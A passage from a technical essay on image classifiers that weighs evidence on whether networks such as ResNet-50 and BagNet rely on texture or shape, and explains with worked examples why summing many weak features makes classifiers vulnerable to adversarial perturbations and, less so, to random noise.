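| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B transformer | 0.72 | 0.64 |

By this measure, ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape and texture. BagNet-33 scores much higher than ResNet-50 on texture and much lower on shape, which is evidence against the idea that the two work in nearly the same way. The convolutional networks with larger receptive fields tended to score higher on shape and lower on texture.

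The results for adversarial training show that the old ratio can be misleading. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 74% in the cue-conflict test, more than three times that of the ordinary network, but its shape sensitivity on the new benchmark was 0.43, lower than the ordinary network's 0.56. The newer training recipes, which mix several training images together or mask parts of them, improved sensitivity to both shape and texture.

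ResNet-50's nearly equal scores do not show that it uses shape and texture equally. The shape score comes from hourglasses and clocks and the texture score from strawberries and cheetahs, so any difference or similarity between the scores may partly reflect how hard those classes are. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive classes, most of the training methods that should encourage the use of shape no longer had a significant effect. Like the anagrams, the images test what a network can use, which may differ from what it relies on in ordinary photographs.

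### Removing one kind of information

A suppression test deals with ordinary photographs more directly, by removing one kind of information from them and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. Burgert and colleagues ran such a test on 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 broad categories.

They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives most weight to those of similar colour. This smooths fur and grain but keeps strong edges fairly sharp. They disrupted shape by cutting the photographs into square tiles and shuffling the tiles, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second and chose from written labels, which avoids the problem with the icons.

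The table gives each model's accuracy after each change as a share of its accuracy on the original photographs. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, ViT is a transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained on captioned images.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
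| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost only a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but nearly three-quarters after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test may have made this look like reliance on texture.

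The pattern also holds beyond the 16 categories, over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network kept 62% of its accuracy on average after texture smoothing and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle, and 88% of classes lost more accuracy from the shuffle. The exceptions included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have a conspicuous repeating pattern. Farahat and colleagues likewise found that scrambling features reduces accuracy unusually little for zebras. Results were similar when two kinds of information were removed at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

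The balance depends on the subject of the pictures. Networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs relied much more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. The reliance on texture makes sense, because a field of crops has a distinctive surface but may have no distinctive outline.

The exact percentages are less reliable for two reasons. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with great confidence, and these probably contain more evidence than usual, so a network can lose some of it and still classify them correctly. The newer networks may also score high partly because many of their training recipes erase rectangles from images or paste in pieces of other images, which makes a shuffled photograph less unfamiliar. Newer training is not enough by itself, though, since EfficientNet kept only 24% after the finer shuffle.

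The seams between tiles also reduce accuracy. As a control, the researchers copied the seams from a shuffled picture and laid them over the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% after a full shuffle, so the seams alone caused about half of the loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the seams and 35% after the shuffle, so some of the difference between old and new networks comes from how much the seams affect them.

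### What shuffled tiles can test

The cuts of the 6 by 6 shuffle also break up many patches, whatever those patches contain, and we can work out how many. Take a window $w$ pixels wide and tiles $t$ pixels wide. Along one direction, the window can start at $t$ different positions within a tile, and at $t-w+1$ of them it ends before the next cut. It must avoid the cuts in both directions, so the share of windows that stay intact is about

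$$\left(\frac{t-w+1}{t}\right)^2$$

On a 224-pixel image, the tiles are about 74 pixels wide with the 3 by 3 grid and about 37 with the 6 by 6 grid. With the finer grid, the share of 33-pixel windows that fit entirely inside one tile is $(5/37)^2$, or about 2%.

| Window width | Intact with 3 × 3 grid | Intact with 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 80% | 61% |
| 17 pixels | 61% | 32% |
| 33 pixels | 32% | 2% |
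| 65 pixels | 2% | 0% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with the coarse grid, which leaves a third of the 33-pixel windows intact but hardly any 65-pixel ones. It kept 28% with the fine grid, which destroys nearly all the 33-pixel windows. This is roughly what we would expect from a network that relies on regions about as large as BagNet-33's patches. Most 9-pixel details survive the fine grid, so it should have lowered the network's accuracy less if the network relied mostly on those. The coarse grid should have lowered accuracy more if the network needed the outline of the whole object.

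So although Burgert and colleagues argue against the texture hypothesis, the large drop they report fits Brendel and Bethge's view of how small the features are. The estimate of size is rough because a beak can remain recognisable after losing a corner, and the seams do harm unrelated to feature size. The photographs were also easy, so a third of the usual windows may be enough to classify them.

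Shuffling is a poor way to tell texture from shape because many textures are coarse. It can separate an ear from fine fur, since a cut through the ear spoils it while a cut through the fur leaves fur on both sides. But a single brick in a wall or blotch on a giraffe's coat may span 30 pixels or more, and a cut through it breaks the pattern just as it breaks an ear. Some repeating patterns, such as those of corn and zebras, survive shuffling, probably because enough of the repeats escape damage. Elsewhere, a loss of accuracy could come from damage to either texture or shape.

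Burgert and colleagues checked whether shuffling preserves texture. They measured how much the brightness varies within small areas and how much fine detail remains, and found no loss in either. However, both measures have a maximum of 1, so they cannot reflect the extra edges at the seams between shuffled pieces. Both also measure only the amount of detail, not whether a pattern is still whole.

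Testing BagNet-33 on the same shuffled photographs would help explain ResNet-50's drop in accuracy. BagNet-33 ignores how patches are arranged, so its accuracy would drop only because shuffling breaks some patches and creates new patterns along the seams. If ResNet-50's accuracy dropped no more than BagNet-33's, there would be no need to assume that ResNet-50 depends on anything larger than those patches.

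### The reply from blurred and bent photographs

Jiang and colleagues object that a loss of accuracy depends on how much useful information the change removed as well as on how much the network relied on it. If shuffling does more damage to a photograph than smoothing does, a network can lose more from shuffling even if it relies mostly on texture. Burgert and colleagues took measurements of their own pictures, but these do not settle whether shuffling does more damage. For instance, sliding a photograph five pixels to one side sharply lowers their shape scores, though it still shows the same object.

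To compare different kinds of damage, Jiang and colleagues developed an index of how much harder the classes become to tell apart. They first describe each image with handcrafted measurements of how strongly it varies at different scales and in different directions, taken over the whole image and over smaller regions. They then find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 classes in the unaltered photographs. Let $S_B$ measure how far apart the class averages lie, and $S_W$ how widely the images of each class scatter around their own average. Separability is $J=S_B/S_W$, and the index is

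$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If blurring lowers $J$ from 4 to 3, the index is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues used the smooth bending mentioned earlier to disrupt shape and Gaussian blur to weaken texture. They applied each change at many strengths and compared the networks' accuracy at equal values of the index. All five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, lost more accuracy under blur than under bending. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

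The difference between the effects of blur and distortion is modest at the one setting with figures for each network. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion, while EfficientNet kept 75% and 73%. This comparison does not match blur and distortion by the index, so it does not contradict the main result, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the matching.

The matching may be unreliable. The index measures what handcrafted features can detect, which may differ from what a network needs. It also describes each photograph with as many as 512 numbers, and uses the same 800 photographs to find the best combinations of those numbers and to measure the separability. The combinations can therefore fit accidental details of particular photographs, and then almost any alteration will look like a loss of information about the class.

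The index may also exaggerate the harm done by bending. Its measurements depend on position, so moving part of an object can change them even if the part is still easy to recognise. Jiang and colleagues criticise the earlier shape scores for the same weakness. If it affects the index much, a fairly harmless bend would get the same value as a harsher blur, and blur would look worse for almost any network. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability, but these do not remove the doubt about the handcrafted features.

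Even with perfect matching, blur would not isolate texture. Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ reduces the contrast of a striped pattern that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels to a fraction

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

of its original value. In the setting described above, $\sigma$ is 2 pixels. About 93% of the contrast then remains for stripes that repeat every 33 pixels, 73% for 16 pixels, 29% for 8 pixels, and less than 1% for 4 pixels. So the blur removes very fine detail, whether it belongs to fur or to a cat's whiskers, and leaves coarse textures such as a giraffe's blotches nearly untouched. Burgert and colleagues preferred the bilateral filter for this reason. By one of their measures, the edges in the filtered pictures had a correlation of 0.86 with the original edges, compared with 0.58 for Gaussian blur.

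Bending is an equally imperfect test of shape, because it changes an object's proportions and outline without breaking its contours. A cat in a bent photograph still has ears and eyes, though some are squashed. A network that relied on local shape could therefore do better on bent images than on blurred ones, which is what Jiang and colleagues observed.

### What both sides can accept

The two sets of results are compatible when we consider the size of the detail each change affects. The blur mainly removes detail finer than about 8 pixels, and the 6 by 6 shuffle breaks up nearly every region 33 pixels wide. Both changes would reduce the accuracy of a network that recognises an ear from a sharp edge within a 33-pixel patch, or of one that recognises a coarse weave made of thin threads. Neither experiment suggests that a standard ResNet-50 depends mostly on the outline of the whole object.

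Both groups also find that colour matters least on ImageNet photographs and that the networks differ widely. In the tests of Jiang and colleagues, five transformers kept an average of about 84% of their accuracy under either blur or distortion, while the five convolutional networks averaged 68% under blur and 72% under distortion. Given these differences and the improvement that Burgert and colleagues found with newer training, it is unwise to apply the result for a standard ResNet-50 to current classifiers.

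An experiment with BagNet gives a rough idea of how much shape a patch can hold. Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on the repainted version of ImageNet and tested them on other repainted photographs:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, ordinary photographs | Top-5 accuracy, repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
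| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

They took the BagNets' drop in accuracy as a sign that repainting removes local texture and forces a network to combine information over longer distances. But BagNet-33 cannot combine information over longer distances, and its top five predictions still included the right label for nearly half the repainted photographs. Some of the original texture may survive the repainting, but much of the remaining evidence is probably pieces of contour. If so, BagNet-9 depends almost entirely on texture and colour, while the patches of BagNet-33 contain a good deal of both texture and local shape.

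## Why a sum of many weak features can be easy to fool

BagNet averages the scores of several hundred small patches, which might show fur or the edge of an ear. Combining many scores can make a classifier accurate because their errors tend to cancel, but it can also make the classifier easy to fool because an attacker can shift all the scores in the same direction.

### Tiny changes that add up

Take a classifier that multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes by whether the sum is positive. An attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. To lower the sum as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. If $m$ is the average size of a weight, the sum falls by

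$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

The max norm of this perturbation is $\epsilon$ regardless of the number of inputs, but its effect on the sum grows in proportion to that number. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes this argument for linear models. If each input instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the changes cancel, and with weights of equal size $m$ the sum typically moves by about $\epsilon\,m\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 inputs, the original perturbation has 100 times the effect of the random one.

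The paper tests the argument on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white. That change is easy to see, though the digits remain legible. A change of about one brightness level per pixel altered the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave to an ImageNet photograph.

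Adding random noise to the training images gave almost no protection against attacks. One kind of digit-recognition network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images after ordinary training and 86.2% after training with noise of the same size as the attack's changes. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, correct the assumption that the weights keep their size as the number of inputs grows. Designers usually start training with weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that the sum stays on the same scale. The coordinated change then grows with $\sqrt{n}$ while the random one stays constant, so the ratio between them is still $\sqrt{n}$.

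### An example with 10,000 features

Suppose a classifier has 10,000 independent features, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. Positive values favour the true class, so a single feature is right only 51.2% of the time.

The sum of the features has a mean of 10,000 × 0.03 = 300. Because the features vary independently, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ = 100. The sum is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so it is right 99.87% of the time.

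| Change to each feature | Mean of the sum | Standard deviation of the sum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | 99.87% |
| Shift of 0.06 against the true class | −300 | 100 | 0.13% |
| Shift of 0.06 in a random direction | 300 | 100.2 | 99.86% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 2.83 | 300 | 300 | 84% |

The coordinated shift lowers each feature's accuracy only from 51.2% to 48.8%, but it reverses almost all of the sum's answers. Shifts of the same size in random directions have almost no effect. Random noise has to be about 47 times as large as the shift to lower the sum's accuracy to 84%, and no amount of noise can lower it below 50%, because the mean of the sum stays positive.

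A shift of twice the mean reverses the sum whether there are 100 features or a million. The number of features matters because it determines how weak each one can be while the sum remains accurate. To keep accuracy at 99.87%, the mean of each feature has to be $3/\sqrt{n}$:

| Number of features | Mean of each | Accuracy of one alone | Shift that leaves 0.13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 99.87% | 6 |
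| 100 | 0.3 | 61.8% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 51.2% | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 50.1% | 0.006 |

As the evidence is spread over more features, the max norm of the attack shrinks, but its Euclidean length is 6 in every row. So using many weak features makes the classifier here easier to fool if the attacker has a limit on the change to each feature, but not if the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change.

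### One strong feature among many weak ones

A classifier might avoid the problem by relying on stronger evidence. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analyse a model in which it can do so only by giving up some accuracy. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features each lean slightly towards it:

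$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The second expression means that each weak feature follows a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. The worked example uses these features with $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03. The attacker can shift every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06, which is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The strong feature takes only the values +1 and −1, and a shift of 0.06 is too small to turn one into the other.

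Tsipras and colleagues prove that if any classifier, linear or not, is right on at least a share $1-\delta$ of ordinary examples, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can then have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 99.87% has less than 3%.

Attacked examples of one class look exactly like certain ordinary examples of the other. After the attack, an example of class +1 usually has a strong feature that indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. An ordinary example of class −1 looks the same whenever its strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of these ordinary examples wrong, so it must answer −1 on at least four-fifths of them. It must then also answer −1 on at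 least four-fifths of the attacked examples that look the same, so it classifies at most a fifth of those correctly. They make up 95% of all attacked examples, so the correct answers among them amount to at most 19% of the total. In the remaining 5%, the strong feature was already wrong, so after the attack all the features indicate the wrong class.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the weak features are made slightly stronger, ordinary training gives a standard linear classifier over 99% accuracy without the attack and under 1% with it. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely predicted the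 digit, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation with the digit was below a certain level.

The theorem depends on the assumption that only weak features can raise accuracy above 95%. In photographs, strong features alone may be enough to exceed that, since people recognise most objects despite small changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, and that a network may rely on fragile features even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

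In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that the second possibility can occur. In their model, each example lies near one of $k$ well-separated centres in a space of $d$ dimensions, and each centre belongs to one of two classes. A two-layer network with a separate unit for each centre would withstand perturbations of Euclidean length on the order of $\sqrt{d}$. Gradient descent, the usual training method, instead produces units that average the centres of a class. The resulting network fails against perturbations of length on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$, which is ten times shorter when there are 100 centres.

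The features in this model are strong, since closeness to a centre almost determines the class. The network becomes fragile because of how it combines them. Training it to predict the individual centre, rather than just the class, restores robustness. The proof requires centres at right angles to each other and small starting weights. It shows that training can create avoidable fragility, but not that this happens in an ImageNet network.

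### How much larger random noise has to be

The gap between random and coordinated changes is not limited to weighted sums. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compare two distances for the same image. The first, $r_{\text{adv}}$, is the Euclidean length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The second, $r_{\text{rand}}$, is how far one has to go in a randomly chosen direction before the label changes. If the boundary between the classes is nearly flat around the image,

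$$\frac{r_{\text{rand}}}{r_{\text{adv}}}\approx\sqrt{d}$$

up to a moderate factor that depends on the direction drawn. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest route to the boundary, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length helps to reach it. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388.

In the worked example, the sum is typically 300, and it falls to zero if every feature shifts by 0.03 against the class. Independent noise needs a standard deviation of about 3, or about 100 times that shift, to move the sum as much. The earlier ratio of 47 is smaller mainly because it used a shift of 0.06, twice what a typical example requires.

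Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within only $m$ randomly selected dimensions, which makes the ratio $\sqrt{d/m}$. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, and this may still be too faint to see. They checked the formula on four combinations of network and dataset, including VGG-19 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The average ratios were within about 10% of the prediction for selections as small as 1% of the dimensions. For purely random noise, the theorem requires an even flatter boundary.

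Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculate how unlikely random perturbations are to expose such a weakness. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance $\epsilon$ from an image with $n$ numbers, and we draw a perturbation at random from all those with a length of at most $\delta$. The probability that it changes the label is at most

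$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, $n$ is 3,072. Even for random perturbations up to ten times as long as the shortest attack, the bound is about one in ten million.

In their experiments, an attack on ResNet-50 succeeded on 94.2% of ImageNet images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the one the attack had found. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for only 2.5% of the images. But in a similar test on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the share was about 41%, whereas the bound would allow only about 0.02%. Treating the boundary as flat may be a poor approximation there, or the attack may have missed the shortest perturbation. Finding one about 1.6 times longer than necessary would produce the discrepancy.

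The protection against random noise also depends on keeping the noise's total length fixed as the image grows, as the bound does. If every pixel instead receives noise of a fixed strength, the total length grows with $\sqrt{n}$ and the probability of an error need not shrink. In the worked example, noise with a standard deviation of 2.83 leaves 84% accuracy for any number of features, as long as the sum is right 99.87% of the time without the added noise. Adding features makes the attack fainter but doesn't make the classifier more resistant to this kind of noise.

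Sutton and colleagues add the condition that typical images must stay some distance from the boundary as the number of dimensions grows. If that distance shrinks towards zero, random perturbations cause errors at a steady rate, and the difference between the effects of noise and of an attack disappears.

### Errors that do not average out

Based on the example, a classifier of this kind should be vulnerable to attacks but fairly resistant to random noise. The example therefore doesn't explain why a network would fail under mild noise. That failure probably occurs because the noise affects many features in the same way.

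If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average over $n$ features is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding features shrinks the second term but not the first. The average error approaches zero as $n$ grows if the errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), but averaging doesn't help if they are identical ($\rho = 1$).

Suppose a disturbance in the worked example adds the same random amount to all 10,000 features of an image. If that amount has a standard deviation of 0.03, accuracy drops to 83%. Noise that is independent across features would need a standard deviation of 3, a hundred times as large, to do the same damage. A disturbance that consistently lowers every feature by 0.03 reduces accuracy to 50%, and a consistent shift of 0.06 has the same effect as the attack, even though nobody computed it to fool the classifier.

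Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel can produce a shared bias inside a network. Suppose a filter gives 0 on a plain wall, and pixel noise makes its output vary around 0 with standard deviation $s$. The network then sets negative values to zero, which raises the average output from 0 to $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$. The network applies the same filter everywhere, so every plain patch gets the same upward bias. If later layers treat that response as evidence for a grainy surface, averaging over BagNet's 576 patches will not remove the mistake.

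Other disturbances can bias a filter's output downwards. For example, blurred edges can bring the output of an edge-detecting filter closer to zero (*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, 2021).

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that such shared shifts matter in practice. Many networks rescale each internal map using a mean and a standard deviation measured during training. The researchers replaced these with values measured on the damaged images, without using labels or retraining the network. This raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% across 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and bad weather. Its accuracy on clean images is about 76%, so the correction recovered roughly a third of the loss.

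That average covers much more than random noise, and the correction changes each map's spread as well as its mean. The correction also no longer helped a larger network that had first been trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Shared shifts therefore seem to be an important but avoidable weakness of ordinary ImageNet networks.

### Where real networks differ from the example

The example's least realistic assumption is that the features are independent. Neighbouring BagNet patches overlap, and all patches in a photograph share its lighting and camera. If every pair of the 10,000 features had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of their sum would be about 1,005 instead of 100, and accuracy would fall from 99.87% to 62%. To restore the original accuracy, each feature would need a mean of about 0.3, and the shift that reverses the answers would also have to be ten times as large.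 Real features that classify accurately when summed are therefore probably fewer or stronger than those in the example, and it probably takes a larger shift to reverse their answers.

An experiment with image size gives some idea of how much this matters. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same pictures at widths from 64 to 400 pixels, a 39-fold increase in the number of inputs. They measured the mean squared change per pixel that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images. This figure should fall 39-fold if all the added pixels were independent evidence and the networks were no more accurate, but it should not fall at all if each added pixel repeated its neighbour.

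For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell about 6-fold on photographs of food and more than 20-fold when the task was to identify which AI program had generated a picture. Both results lie between the two extremes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger where classification depends on weaker cues, which fits the argument about weak features. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and the researchers leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

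Real networks are not linear either. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested the path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many separate linear regions. But the slope can change little across those regions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the slope at the original image predicted the damage from small attacks well, even in trained networks. For such attacks, approximate linearity is probably enough for the argument to hold.

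Even a network that has learned no useful features can be fooled by a small step along the slope. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for convolutional networks with random weights. Under mild conditions on the design and the image, a single step along the slope usually reverses the network's answer, and the step's length is on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the image's length. A trained network's vulnerability to small attacks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it relies on many weak features.

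The example also lets the attacker change every feature freely. A real attacker can change only the pixels, and because patches overlap, a change that lowers one patch's score may raise another's. Some weak features, such as the blurred outline of something tall and narrow, hardly respond to faint pixel changes. A weak feature is fragile only if a small change to the pixels can shift its value by about as much as that value differs between classes.

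An attacker who can change only part of the picture has to move each feature further. With access to 100 of the 10,000 features, the attacker would have to move each by 3, rather than 0.03, to bring a typical sum down to zero. That works only if the classifier's features can take such extreme values.

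## How networks behave under noise and local tampering

If a network adds up thousands of independent weak features, it should withstand a lot of random noise but fail under a faint coordinated change. It should also be hard to fool by altering one corner of the picture, because most of the features lie elsewhere. Measurements on real networks fit some of these predictions and contradict the rest.

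### Noise, blur and people

AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean ImageNet photographs wrong, according to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) raises its error rate to 88.6%, averaged over five strengths. Changes in brightness raise it only to 56.5%.

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), moderate noise sharply reduced the accuracy of three networks but hardly affected people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), people lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while networks did the opposite. Because the strengths of blur and noise can't be measured on a common scale, only this difference between people and networks is informative. Blur mostly removes fine detail, while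 noise also adds false detail, which seems to have misled the networks more than it misled people.

Nobody seems to have published BagNet's accuracy under noise, blur or reduced contrast. The benchmark in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) covers 52 networks, but no BagNet. BagNet's design gives only a rough idea of what to expect. BagNet-33 averages 576 patch scores, but only about 46 patches of that size fit in the image without overlapping. If noise disturbs non-overlapping patches independently, averaging shrinks the errors about sevenfold, rather than the 24-fold expected from 576 independent scores. Surrounding pixels can also help a network reduce the influence of independent pixel noise, according to *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023), and a BagNet has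 few surrounding pixels to use. BagNet may therefore do worse under noise than ResNet-50, but this is a guess.

The benchmark shows that ordinary networks could overcome their early weakness. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and 90 people on the same 17 sets of altered photographs, sketches and silhouettes. The best networks matched or beat people on most of the sets, although the people again had only a fifth of a second per image. A large transformer trained on 14 million images exceeded people's average accuracy. The amount of training data had the largest effect, and convolutional networks trained on up to 940 million images also did far better than those trained on ImageNet alone.

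Training methods affect how well networks handle noise, even without more data. Some networks trained with random crops, colour distortion and blur did unusually well under noise and low contrast, though their training had not included noisy images. So convolutional networks do not inevitably perform poorly under noise. These results are from 2021, and today's best networks probably do better. But scale alone may not be enough. *Comparative Vision Science*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that transformers trained on controlled sets of images still had limited success with unfamiliar kinds of image unless the training data included enough relevant examples.

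### What errors in noise imply about attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near an image, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each number causes an error with probability $\mu$. The nearest error then lies at a Euclidean distance of

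$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the curve below it. The number of pixels does not appear because, as before, only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters.

For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is about −2.33, so noise with $\sigma=0.1$ implies an error at distance 0.23. Noise of that strength on a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is.

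Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, they used the rate at which noise made the network answer "miniature poodle" to predict an error of that class at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024. Counting errors for only one class can therefore miss a much closer error in another.

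The agreement is good evidence that networks are roughly linear at this scale, but it does not show what kind of features they use. The same formula holds for a linear classifier that relies on one strong feature and for one that adds up 10,000 weak ones.

A second result holds without assuming a flat boundary. If a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, where $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This would apply even to a network that used only the outlines of whole objects. For the median distance to reach 0.5 at $\sigma=0.1$, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 3.5 million. The theorem covers noisy copies, not the clean photograph, but it is a strong reason not to treat adversarial examples as a sign that a network relies on small features in particular.

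Training on noisy images helps, though less generally than one might hope. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with added Gaussian noise:

| Training | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise, then JPEG compression | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% | 45.2% |
| With noise | 67.5% | 40.3% | 39.0% |

Compressing the noisy images removed most of the benefit of noise training, although people can barely see the difference compression makes. The network had apparently learned to handle one kind of noise very well without becoming insensitive to fine detail in general. Noise training moderately improved resistance to attacks, unlike in the earlier experiments on handwritten digits.

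### Crops that change their label

Networks can also fail on unaltered natural images. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, cut every square of a given size from each of 500 ImageNet photographs and resized it to the network's input size. They then looked for pairs of neighbouring crops where a network classified one correctly and the other incorrectly. Many of these pairs were only one pixel apart, a shift that removes one row or column and adds another on the opposite side.

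A similar test compared crops with versions two pixels narrower. Among crops four-fifths as wide as the photograph's shorter side, almost 2% had a smaller version that changed whether ResNet's top five guesses included the right label. Among crops one-fifth as wide, almost 8% did. About half of these changes were from wrong to right.

Some changes of this kind are unavoidable, because a classifier that recognises a dog's face but not the grass beside it must change its answer somewhere as the crop slides from one to the other. The size of the change is more informative. For 40 pairs of crops that differed by a two-pixel reduction, the network's confidence differed by 56 points on average, while people's success rate differed by 14.5 points. This comparison favours people because the researchers chose pairs on which the network had failed. Earlier researchers instead chose crops for which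 people's recognition dropped sharply, and found that the networks' accuracy on those crops fell only gradually.

One possible explanation is that the networks are sensitive to an object's position. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two versions of a small network. One took the maximum response over the whole image, which should make position irrelevant, and the other took maxima over small regions. When they moved a 12-pixel picture by one pixel against a black background, the label changed in about 10% of cases with the first version and 75% with the second. But when they moved the edges of a 12-pixel crop by one pixel, the label still changed for about 65% of crops with the first version, so something about the changed border affected even a network whose output depended little on position.

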